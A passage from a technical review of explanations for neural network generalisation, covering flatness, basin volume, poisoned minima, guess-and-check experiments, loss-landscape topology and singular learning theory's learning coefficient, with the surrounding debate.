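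Theoretical results are also mixed. In *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization*, Wen, Li and Ma (2023) proved that flatness implies generalisation for some two-layer ReLU networks. For others, some of the flattest solutions generalise badly. In one such case, algorithms that search for flat minima still found solutions that generalise, so something other than flatness must have led them to those solutions.

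In newer results, the link between flatness and generalisation still depends on the setting. In 2025, Fan and colleagues found that smaller batches and sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which looks for weights whose neighbours also have low loss, both gave flatter minima and higher test accuracy. Training on more data gave sharper minima but raised accuracy far more. In 2026, the sharpness dimension of Tuci, Korkmaz and colleagues correlated with the generalisation gap in small networks, but its formula contains the learning rate. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the causal role of flatness as still debated. The evidence supports using sharpness to compare networks trained on the same data in similar ways, at least for some architectures, but not a general rule that flatter minima generalise better.

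### Why volume might matter

When a network has many weights, a small difference in flatness can produce an enormous difference in volume. If one basin is twice as wide as another in every direction, it has 2ⁿ times the volume, where n is the number of weights. A search that starts at random would then be far more likely to end in the wider basin.

Volume needs a careful definition, though, because Dinh and colleagues also proved that the low-loss region around any non-trivial minimum of a one-hidden-layer ReLU network has infinite volume. In the example with uv = 6, the loss is below 0.01 when uv is between 5.9 and 6.1. At a given u, this strip has width 0.2/u, so its area between u = 1 and u = 10 is 0.2 · log 10, or about 0.46. The area between 10 and 100 is the same, as is the area between 100 and 1,000, and the total has no limit. Researchers therefore restrict the weights to a box, weight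 each region by the probability of starting there, or measure only the part near a solution. (How fast the volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls is a different quantity, which depends on singularities.)

Wu and colleagues studied basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which gradient flow reaches a given minimum. They found that four ways of choosing random starting weights all led to solutions that generalised. A ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, for example, always fitted the training data and reached 79% to 85% test accuracy. Replacing SGD with full-batch gradient descent on MNIST lowered accuracy by at most about 1.5 percentage points. They concluded that the basins of good minima fill almost all of the region where training starts.

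If the starting weights are drawn uniformly from some region, the probability of starting in a basin is the basin's share of that region's volume. The conclusion is therefore correct for such starts, but it restates the observation that random starts usually lead to good solutions. Explaining the observation requires an independent reason why the good basins are larger.

Wu and colleagues constructed solutions that generalise badly. They trained networks on correctly labelled images and, at the same time, on a separate "attack" set with wrong labels, whereas Liu and colleagues began with random labels. They used small convolutional networks with 3,781 weights, fitted to 512 images, and a ResNet-32 with about 500,000 weights, fitted to 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. All the solutions fitted the correctly labelled images, but those with low test accuracy had much greater curvature. Wu and colleagues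 used curvature to estimate volume, and acknowledged that the estimate is rough.

### Poisoned minima

Huang and colleagues measured widths directly. They used similar "poisoned" training, which rewards the network for classifying the training images correctly and a second set of images wrongly. On SVHN, a normally trained ResNet-18 reached 97.1% test accuracy and a poisoned one 28.2%, though both classified every training image correctly. Bad minima are also easy to reach from the usual training path. On a toy task with two interlocking spirals, SGD reached 98.5% test accuracy, but poisoned training found solutions below 53%, close to guessing, near every point they sampled along SGD's path.

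To estimate a basin's volume, they moved away from the solution in 3,000 random directions and recorded the distance r at which the training loss reached 0.1. The volume is then

V = ωₙ · average of rⁿ

where n is the number of weights and ωₙ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions. On SVHN, the good basins were at least 10,000 orders of magnitude larger than the bad ones.

This huge ratio can come from a small difference in width. Huang and colleagues' ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 had 269,722 weights, so a basin only 9% wider in every direction has about 10 to the power 10,000 times the volume. The estimate also depends almost entirely on the largest sampled distance, because raising r to such a high power makes the others negligible. And it misses any part of the low-loss region that a straight line from the solution can't reach without leaving the region.

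A further experiment by Huang and colleagues tested whether this preference affects what SGD finds. They arranged points of two classes in rings, so that a circle between the rings would separate them. The network learned the circle when the gap between the rings was wide. They then narrowed the gap, so that any separating circle had to pass very close to the points and small changes to the weights would misclassify some of them, and SGD found irregular boundaries instead. This is better evidence than a correlation, because they changed the sharpness of the correct solution and training stopped finding it. It also shows that a preference for flat solutions can lead to worse generalisation.

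### Guessing the weights

If volume explains generalisation, gradient descent should be unnecessary. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) tested this with Guess and Check, which draws random weights until the network classifies every training example correctly. They concluded that the architecture accounts for most of a network's generalisation, and the bias of SGD for much less. The method works only on tiny tasks, because random guesses at 16 two-class labels are all correct about once in 65,536 attempts, and each extra label halves the chance.

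Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, repeated the comparison with 2,000 small convolutional networks per method, each fitted to 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. With the starting weights that Chiang and colleagues had used, average test accuracy was 82.8% for guessing and 83.6% for SGD. But those weights were so large that as soon as a network fitted the images, the loss became tiny and SGD almost stopped. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%, but guessing did not improve, because rescaling a layer doesn't change how a ReLU network classifies images.

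Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from guessed networks that already fitted the training data, and test accuracy improved in almost every case. Most of the volume of solutions that fit the training data perfectly therefore has moderate test accuracy here, and SGD moves to a small part of it with higher accuracy. Even so, 82.8% is far above the 50% expected from chance. *Neural Redshift* (2024) attributes the success of guessing to the architecture rather than the loss, because the way the architecture turns weights into functions makes simple functions common. In its experiments, the result held with a different loss function but not with an architecture designed to lack this bias.

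Pakman and colleagues extended the comparison to 600 training images by using networks in which each weight is either 1 or −1. To estimate how many weight settings give each combination of training and test accuracy, they used a random walk that avoids combinations it has already visited often. For a network with 75,958 weights, the table compares the most common test accuracy among weight settings that classify every training image correctly with the average test accuracy for gradient descent.

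| Training images | MNIST, random solution | MNIST, gradient descent | Fashion-MNIST, random solution | Fashion-MNIST, gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 31.7% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 62.1% | 76.5% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 67.3% | 76.4% |

The advantage of gradient descent fell from about 30 percentage points to 13.5 on MNIST, and from 27 to 9 on Fashion-MNIST. Pakman and colleagues concluded that volume matters more as the dataset grows. This could explain why guessing did poorly on tiny datasets, while *High-entropy advantage in neural networks' generalizability* (2026) found that typical solutions were often as good as those from SGD when there was more data. The trend is less clear in the ratio of errors. On MNIST, random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.2 times as many with 600. On Fashion-MNIST,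 the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

There is now also a proof that random solutions can generalise. Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, considered ReLU networks of width W and depth D, with weights drawn uniformly from all settings in a box that fit n training examples to within a small tolerance. Suppose a smaller network, of width w and depth d, closely approximates the true function. Then, with high probability, the share of new inputs on which the random network's error exceeds the tolerance is at most about

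w · d · W · D / n

up to constants and logarithmic factors. The large network has roughly W²D weights, so the bound can be informative with fewer examples than weights if w and d are small enough. It holds because one can build the small network into the large one in a vast number of ways, for instance by changing the weights of neurons whose output the rest of the network ignores. These copies fill more volume than the solutions that generalise badly.

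The theorem assumes that a small network explains the data. Such an assumption can't be derived from the training landscape, as the two-weight model showed. Pakman and colleagues make a related criticism of the volume hypothesis. Whether a solution generalises depends on data outside the training set, so they regard volume as a consequence of the architecture's bias towards simple functions, not a fundamental explanation.

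### Better solutions with smaller volumes

Fan and colleagues tested the hypothesis by training networks on different amounts of correctly labelled data, then measuring each network's basin on the loss landscape of a small dataset. They used Huang and colleagues' method with 500 directions. A fully connected network reached 67.5% test accuracy after training on 60 MNIST images and 97.7% after training on all 60,000. But on the landscape of the 60 images, the less accurate network had the larger basin. The result was the same on CIFAR-10.

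A network trained on only those 60 images may fit them more closely and so start further below the loss cutoff, which would make its basin look larger. But Fan and colleagues found the same order with other cutoffs, so this is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

Their results support the claim that training tends to find solutions with large volumes, but contradict the claim that a larger volume means better generalisation, because the best solutions on the small dataset's landscape had small volumes. More data helps by shrinking the basins of poor solutions faster than those of better ones, until a better solution has the largest basin. When the MNIST dataset grew tenfold, the basin that training found became about a third narrower.

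In the poisoning experiments, networks have to fit extra examples as well as the original ones, and Fan and colleagues found that fitting extra examples reduces volume even when their labels are correct. A small basin is therefore not in itself a sign of poor generalisation. Wrong labels do seem to have an additional effect, since they shrank the basins more than the same amount of correctly labelled data did.

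The pattern did not always hold on the spiral and modular arithmetic tasks, where networks trained on larger datasets sometimes had the larger basins. Fan and colleagues suggest that many small basins could together take up more volume than a few large ones. They also extended training on the arithmetic task from 500 to 5,000 epochs and observed grokking. Test accuracy rose dramatically while training loss hardly changed, yet the basin steadily shrank.

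### Stretching weight space

Flatness and volume are both geometric properties. In the earlier one-weight landscape, a fourfold stretch made the sharper minimum the flatter one without changing the bars. It also reversed which minimum had the larger volume. Around the upper minimum, the interval where the loss is within 0.01 of its value at that minimum is about 0.2 wide. Around the lower minimum, the stretch widens this interval from about 0.1 to 0.4.

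The topology can also change while flatness and volume near the minima stay the same. Raising the ridge from 3 to 5 changes the upper minimum's bar to [1, 5) without affecting the curvature or the width of either interval.

Slightly stretching the weight space of a large network can reverse a comparison of volumes between minima. For a network with 269,722 weights, stretching the surroundings of a bad minimum by about 9% in every direction would cancel a volume difference of 10,000 orders of magnitude. If the stretch fades out smoothly farther away, it is a homeomorphism, so every sublevel set keeps its Betti numbers.

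Geometry can still matter to training despite this dependence on coordinates. The distribution of starting weights and the steps of gradient descent both depend on the coordinates too, so stretching them while keeping the same training procedure can lead to a different solution. Flatness and volume could help explain such a change, but the landscape's topology could not, because it stays the same. Dinh and colleagues draw the narrower conclusion that a link between flatness and generalisation is meaningful only for a specified choice of coordinates.

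Connectedness and volume are easy to confuse because one definition of flatness uses both. Under that definition, a minimum's flatness is the volume of the connected region around it where the loss stays below some level. Topology determines whether two solutions share such a region, but not the region's volume. If a low-loss path joins a good solution to a bad one, as in Lubana and colleagues' experiments, both lie in the same region at that level, so its total volume can't distinguish them. Distinguishing them by volume then requires measuring only a local part of the region, as Huang and colleagues did.

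Results about flatness or volume therefore need a further argument before they can support a topological explanation. Wu et al. and Huang et al. measured curvature and the width of basins, not the number of pieces or holes. Evidence for topology would have to come from comparing networks that have similar flatness and volume but differ topologically. The closest example so far is Yang et al.'s comparison of two phases with almost the same curvature but different connectivity, though the training settings also differed.

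## Are singularities in the landscape a topological explanation?

Rescaling a network's weights can change its sharpness without changing its predictions. Singular learning theory has a related measure that such rescaling doesn't change. In AXRP's podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (2024), Murfet, who applies the theory to deep learning, says that the mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed it over about 20 years with students and collaborators. The theory studies the set of weights with the lowest possible loss, especially the points, called singularities, where this set crosses itself or where the loss surface around it is unusually flat. Some supporters have claimed that singularities determine how well a network generalises. Because a self-crossing sounds like a topological feature, this claim is easy to read as one about topology.

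In *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, Muta and Imaizumi (2026) call a model singular if several weight settings minimise its expected loss on new data, or if the Hessian at a minimum has a zero eigenvalue. Classical statistics assumes neither happens. ReLU networks break both assumptions, because rescaling a neuron gives a curve of equivalent weights.

### The learning coefficient of w² and w⁴

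Let V(t) be the volume of the weight settings whose loss is within t of the minimum. For small t, and for losses that are analytic (equal to their own power series near each point),

V(t) ≈ c · t^λ · (−log t)^(m−1)

The learning coefficient λ measures how fast the volume shrinks as the permitted loss falls. The multiplicity m is a whole number, often 1. The local learning coefficient is the same quantity with the volume measured only near one solution.

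Take two landscapes with a single weight, one with loss w² and the other with loss w⁴.

| | Loss w² | Loss w⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Weights with loss below t | Between −t^(1/2) and t^(1/2) | Between −t^(1/4) and t^(1/4) |
| V(t) | 2t^(1/2) | 2t^(1/4) |
| Learning coefficient λ | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Pieces of each non-empty sublevel set | 1 | 1 |
| Loss barcode | [0, ∞) | [0, ∞) |

Making t 10,000 times smaller shrinks the first interval 100-fold and the second only 10-fold. But every non-empty sublevel set is a single interval in both cases (a single point at level 0), so the topology is the same.

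No topological property can distinguish these landscapes, because the map h(w) = w·|w| is a homeomorphism and h(w)² = w⁴. Relabelling the weight with h therefore turns one landscape into the other without changing the loss at any point. Since λ differs between them, it can't be a topological property. It depends on how steeply the loss rises, which makes it an analytic and geometric quantity.

λ does survive smoother changes of coordinates. Muta and Imaizumi's proofs use the fact that diffeomorphisms, which are smooth in both directions, leave it unchanged. The map h is not a diffeomorphism, because its inverse has infinite slope at zero. Rescaling a ReLU neuron by a fixed factor is one, however. In the earlier example where rescaling raised the largest curvature from 26 to about 800, λ is 1/2 before and after.

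The Hessian also contains less information than λ. Muta and Imaizumi proved that its rank, the number of directions with non-zero curvature, is at most 2λ at any local minimum of the expected loss. The rank is 0 at the minimum of w⁴, w⁶ and w⁸, but λ is different for each.

### A crossing with the same coefficient

The topology can also change while λ stays the same. The earlier network that predicts u·v·x has loss u²v² if the correct answer is 0, and its zero-loss set is two lines that cross at the origin. In the square where both weights are between −1 and 1,

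V(t) = 4√t · (1 + ½ log(1/t))

so λ = 1/2 and m = 2. If the loss were v² instead, the zero-loss set would be one line and V(t) would be 4√t, so λ = 1/2 and m = 1. A cross and a line are topologically different, since removing the centre of the cross leaves four pieces and removing a point from the line leaves two. Only the multiplicity reflects the difference.

### From volume to generalisation

Watanabe's theorems are about Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner doesn't pick one weight setting. It starts with a prior distribution over all of them and, after seeing n examples, multiplies the prior at w by e^(−nL(w)), where L is the average negative log-likelihood. The free energy F of a region of weight space is minus the logarithm of the total that results there, so the learner favours regions with low free energy. Around a solution w*, up to a term that stays bounded,

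F ≈ n · L(w*) + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n

One can check the middle term directly for the two one-weight landscapes. The integral of e^(−nw²) over all w is √(π/n), and minus its logarithm is ½ log n − 0.57. For w⁴, the same calculation gives ¼ log n − 0.59. Only weights with a loss below about 1/n contribute much to the integral, and their volume is roughly n^(−λ).

In a non-singular model with d weights, λ is d/2 and the formula becomes the Bayesian information criterion, a standard penalty on the number of weights. Singular models have a smaller penalty. Suppose one region has λ = 0.5 and another has λ = 15 but fits better, with a loss 0.01 lower per example. With 1,000 examples, the better fit lowers the total loss by 10 but the extra complexity adds about 100 to the penalty, so the learner favours the first region. Above about 13,800 examples, it favours the second. If two solutions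 have equal loss, the learner favours the one with the smaller λ, which *Patterning* (2026) describes as a preference for simpler solutions.

The link with generalisation comes from adding one more example. The expected loss on it equals the expected rise in free energy, which is about

L(w*) + λ/n

For the network with 512 hidden neurons in the random-label experiment, trained on 50,000 examples, λ = d/2 would make λ/n about 12, far worse than the loss of 2.3 from guessing among ten classes. If λ were 1,000, λ/n would be 0.02. The theory therefore shows how a model with more weights than examples can generalise, provided that λ is small.

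That prediction averages over the whole posterior rather than using the output of one trained network. For a single weight setting drawn at random from the posterior, Murfet gives the formula L + (λ + ν)/n, where ν is the singular fluctuation.

### The coefficient comes from the expected loss

In these theorems, λ describes the expected loss on new data, which depends on the true distribution and not on the training set. In the earlier two-weight model, the training loss is (w₁ − 1)², and its local coefficient is 1/2 at every solution, including (1, 0) with test loss 0 and (1, 10) with test loss 100. The coefficient therefore can't identify the solution that generalises. The expected loss is (w₁ − 1)² + w₂², whose only minimum is (1, 0), where λ = 1. It identifies the good solution only because it already measures error on new data.

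The same problem arises in larger networks. By Cooper's theorem, if a smooth version of the 512-neuron network has any solutions, the training loss has 500,000 directions of positive curvature at a typical one. Its local coefficient is therefore 250,000 at every typical solution, whether or not that solution generalises.

Defenders of the theory see its dependence on the true distribution as a strength, because generalisation means little for a model that can fit noise unless one specifies where new data come from. This is reasonable, but it means that an explanation based on λ needs assumptions about the data, just as explanations based on volume do.

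### "One weird trick"

Hoogland's post *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick* (2023) makes the best-known strong claim, that the singularities of the minimum-loss set "determine generalization performance" and that models near more complex singularities generalise further. Hoogland reasons that a more complex singularity leaves fewer effective weights, which make simpler functions, and that simpler functions generalise better.

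The post is more cautious than its title. Hoogland's biggest doubt was whether results about Bayesian inference apply to SGD. Hoogland also listed the concern that no setting of the weights exactly reproduces the real distribution, although the standard theory assumes that one does. In a comment, Hoogland described the influence of singularities on learning as "exact for the case of Bayesian inference but still conjectural for real NNs".

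In a companion post, Hoogland simulated random motion on crossing valleys and found that it spent more time near the crossing than standard physics predicts. Hoogland concluded that singularities work because they turn random motion into a useful search for generalisation. A reader objected that this is true only if points near a singularity generalise better. Hoogland replied that the wording was meant to be provocative, "but you're right — it's too much". The revised conclusion is that SGD gets stuck near singularities and that singularities generalise further. This separates the two claims but still assumes the second, which the simulation did not test.

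Hoogland's follow-up experiments weakened the first claim too. On a similar surface, gradient descent with a little noise tended to avoid the crossing and settled there only with more noise or a small added penalty. Hoogland also tried to make a network grok modular addition without weight decay, by adding random movement along the low-loss set. Test accuracy rose temporarily in some versions, but none matched the lasting improvement that weight decay produces.

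The strong claim still circulates. The summary of the talk *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says without qualification that the theory explains why neural networks generalise.

### Does a low coefficient mean a simple function?

Skalse (2023), in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, accepts Watanabe's theorems but denies that they explain generalisation in neural networks. Skalse mainly objects to the inference that a function with a low λ is simple. The theorems hold for any model that meets their assumptions, including models in which complicated functions have the lowest λ.

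Skalse's example is a model with 15 weights that computes

f(x) = θ₁ + θ₂θ₃x + θ₄θ₅θ₆x² + θ₇θ₈θ₉θ₁₀x³ + θ₁₁θ₁₂θ₁₃θ₁₄θ₁₅x⁴

and is trained on one example, with input 1 and label 1. The constant function 1 and the function x⁴ both fit. According to Skalse, x⁴ has the lower λ because more weights can change without affecting the function, so the learner prefers the more complicated answer.

This example doesn't work as stated. Near any solution, the expected loss behaves like a sum of squared errors, one for each of the polynomial's five coefficients. If a coefficient should be zero, its term behaves like u²v², whose minima form a crossing. Otherwise, the term has an ordinary smooth minimum. Each term contributes 1/2 to λ in either case, so λ is 5/2 for every function the model can represent. In the first reply to the post, Murfet was unsure which function had the lower λ.

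But the general point is right, and Murfet accepted it. For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and predicts w(2 − w)·x⁴. If the true function is zero, the expected squared loss near w = 0 is proportional to w², so λ = 1/2. If the true function is x⁴, the loss is proportional to (1 − w)⁴, so λ = 1/4. The more complicated function has the lower coefficient. Changing the prediction to (1 − w)²·x⁴ reverses this, although the model can still represent both functions.

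Murfet replied that λ measures how much information it takes to refine a nearly correct weight setting within a particular model, and was never meant to measure the complexity of a function by itself. Murfet then separated two questions. The first is how over-parameterised models can generalise at all, given the classical penalty on the number of weights, and Murfet thinks the theory comes close to answering it. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on real data. Murfet said the theory gives no deep reason for this, though it reduces the question to why the loss, λ and ν are low for such networks. Skalse agreed that this was exactly the criticism. Murfet also acknowledged that some people had come away believing the theory had answered the second question.

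Hoogland replied that the symmetries in the polynomial model are the same everywhere, whereas in neural networks the important ones appear only at certain weights. For example, a ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring segments have the same slope, the bend between them disappears, and the weights that set its position can vary without changing the function. A simpler function allows more of this variation, so one would expect it to have a lower λ.

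Another commenter gave a similar argument about width. If a network with three hidden neurons generated the data, a network with four has one extra neuron, and the freedom in its weights lowers λ. A single ReLU neuron with 30 standard normal inputs shows how large the effect can be. If the neuron is necessary to represent the true function, λ is 15, because 31 weights with one rescaling symmetry leave 30 effective directions. If the true function is zero, λ is 1/2, because the outgoing weight can be zero while the incoming weights vary freely.

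These replies make it plausible that a low λ is a sign of simplicity in neural networks, and Skalse agreed that the two are almost certainly correlated. But the connection comes from the architecture and the assumption that small networks describe real data well. Skalse's own explanation is a version of the volume hypothesis, in which simple functions correspond to far more weight settings than complex ones.

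### Infinite data and exact singularities

Skalse also objects that the theorems describe the limit of infinite data, where classical theory already explains why models generalise. The puzzle is why networks generalise from datasets that are small compared with what they could fit.

In the theory, the low-loss area concentrates around crossings as the number of examples n grows, but this can happen very slowly. For the loss u²v² and n = 50,000, about 28% of the area with a loss below 1/n lies in the central square where both weights are between −0.1 and 0.1. This square contains a tenth of the length of each zero-loss line, so the area is somewhat concentrated around the crossing. The share tends to 100% as n grows, but reaching 90% takes about 10³⁹ examples.

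Murfet considers the usefulness of the limit an empirical question, and says the free energy formula has worked surprisingly well in small models with little data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* raises two further problems. In networks with many weights, the formula's errors can be enormous for finite datasets. The guarantees also require the singularity to be exact. For example, w⁴ + 0.001w² has λ = 1/2, because the quadratic term dominates very close to zero. But it dominates only at losses below about two millionths, so a learner would need on the order of a million examples before 1/2 described its behaviour better than 1/4, the coefficient for w⁴ alone.

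Because λ is defined in the limit as the permitted loss approaches zero, a solution with a lower λ can still have a smaller volume at a given permitted loss. The loss 10,000w⁴ has a lower λ than w², but at a permitted loss of 0.01, its interval of w is less than a third as wide. It is wider only when the permitted loss is below 0.0001. Fan and colleagues' finding that some of the better solutions have smaller basins therefore doesn't show that these solutions have a higher λ.

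### From a Bayesian learner to SGD

SGD produces one weight setting by following slopes and doesn't sample from a posterior. Skalse doesn't think this is a serious problem, because experiments suggest that gradient descent and Bayesian sampling give similar results. Murfet sees a bigger difference between the two methods. Another commenter, who defended the theory on other points, said the difference matters more than many people realise, because networks that could learn the general rule for modular addition sometimes memorise the examples instead.

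The evidence from small networks supports the more cautious view. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, SGD usually improved the test accuracy of randomly guessed networks that already fitted the training data. *Math for AI safety* (2026) says that the theory is exact for Bayesian learning, "not directly for stochastic gradient descent".

Researchers now often deal with the gap by treating a trained network as the centre of a small Bayesian model made up of nearby weights. *Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) takes this approach and cites several experiments where it revealed useful information about SGD-trained networks. The approach avoids assuming that SGD samples from the posterior over all of weight space. But it describes the solution that training reached, and doesn't by itself explain why training didn't reach a worse one.

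### Measuring the coefficient in trained networks

Exact values of λ are known for only a few kinds of model. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) lists deep linear networks and some networks with one hidden layer, and derives upper bounds for others. For larger networks, researchers use an estimator that Lau and colleagues developed:

1. Start from the trained weights w*.
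2. Take many small, noisy gradient steps, with a pull back towards w*, so that the weights sample the low-loss region nearby.
3. Average the training loss over these samples and subtract the loss at w*.
4. Multiply the difference by n/log n.

The multiplier matches the amount of noise in the sampling. For w², with multiplier k, the samples follow a distribution proportional to e^(−kw²). The average of w² is then 1/(2k), and multiplying by k gives an estimate of 1/2. For w⁴, the average loss is 1/(4k) and the estimate is 1/4. In a real network, the estimate also depends on the sampler's settings and how far it moves, so the estimate describes the surface at a finite scale.

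Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tracked the estimated coefficient while training two Transformers, a language model and a network that learned to solve linear regression problems from examples in its input. Training divided into distinct periods in which it changed, and these changes coincided with significant changes in the networks' internal structure and behaviour. The researchers call this "suggestive evidence" of a link between degeneracy and development. It is not evidence about the generalisation gap, and two quantities that both change during training can easily do so at the same time. According to *Math for AI safety*, this line of research is based mostly on relatively small networks, and its validation is preliminary.

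Grokking is a more direct test, because the network fits its training data both before and after it starts to generalise. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) derives exact formulas for the local coefficient in shallow networks with a quadratic activation to compare memorising solutions with generalising ones. In its experiments, the coefficient's path during training tracked the onset of generalisation and correlated with the severity of grokking across training settings. This supports using λ to distinguish the two kinds of solution in these networks. However, the training settings could affect both the coefficient and the timing of generalisation, so the correlation doesn't show that a change in λ causes the network to generalise.

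In November 2026, Muta and Imaizumi wrote that the relationship between the local coefficient and generalisation had so far been established only empirically. Besides their result on the Hessian, they proved a bound that takes a step towards a theory. It limits how many balls of radius τ can cover the loss functions of all the networks near a solution w₀:

N ≤ (1 + C/(τ − ρ))^(2λ)

Here C and ρ are constants, and τ must be larger than ρ. As in the bounds for training paths, fewer balls mean a tighter limit on the generalisation gap, and 2λ takes the place of the dimension. The bound doesn't explicitly contain the number of weights, and it doesn't require a Bayesian learner.

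But the theorem assumes that the loss is analytic, which excludes ordinary ReLU networks, and that w₀ already has the lowest expected loss on new data. It can bound the gap for networks that stay close to such a solution. It does not show that SGD finds one, or that a solution with a lower λ generalises better than another that fits the training data equally well.
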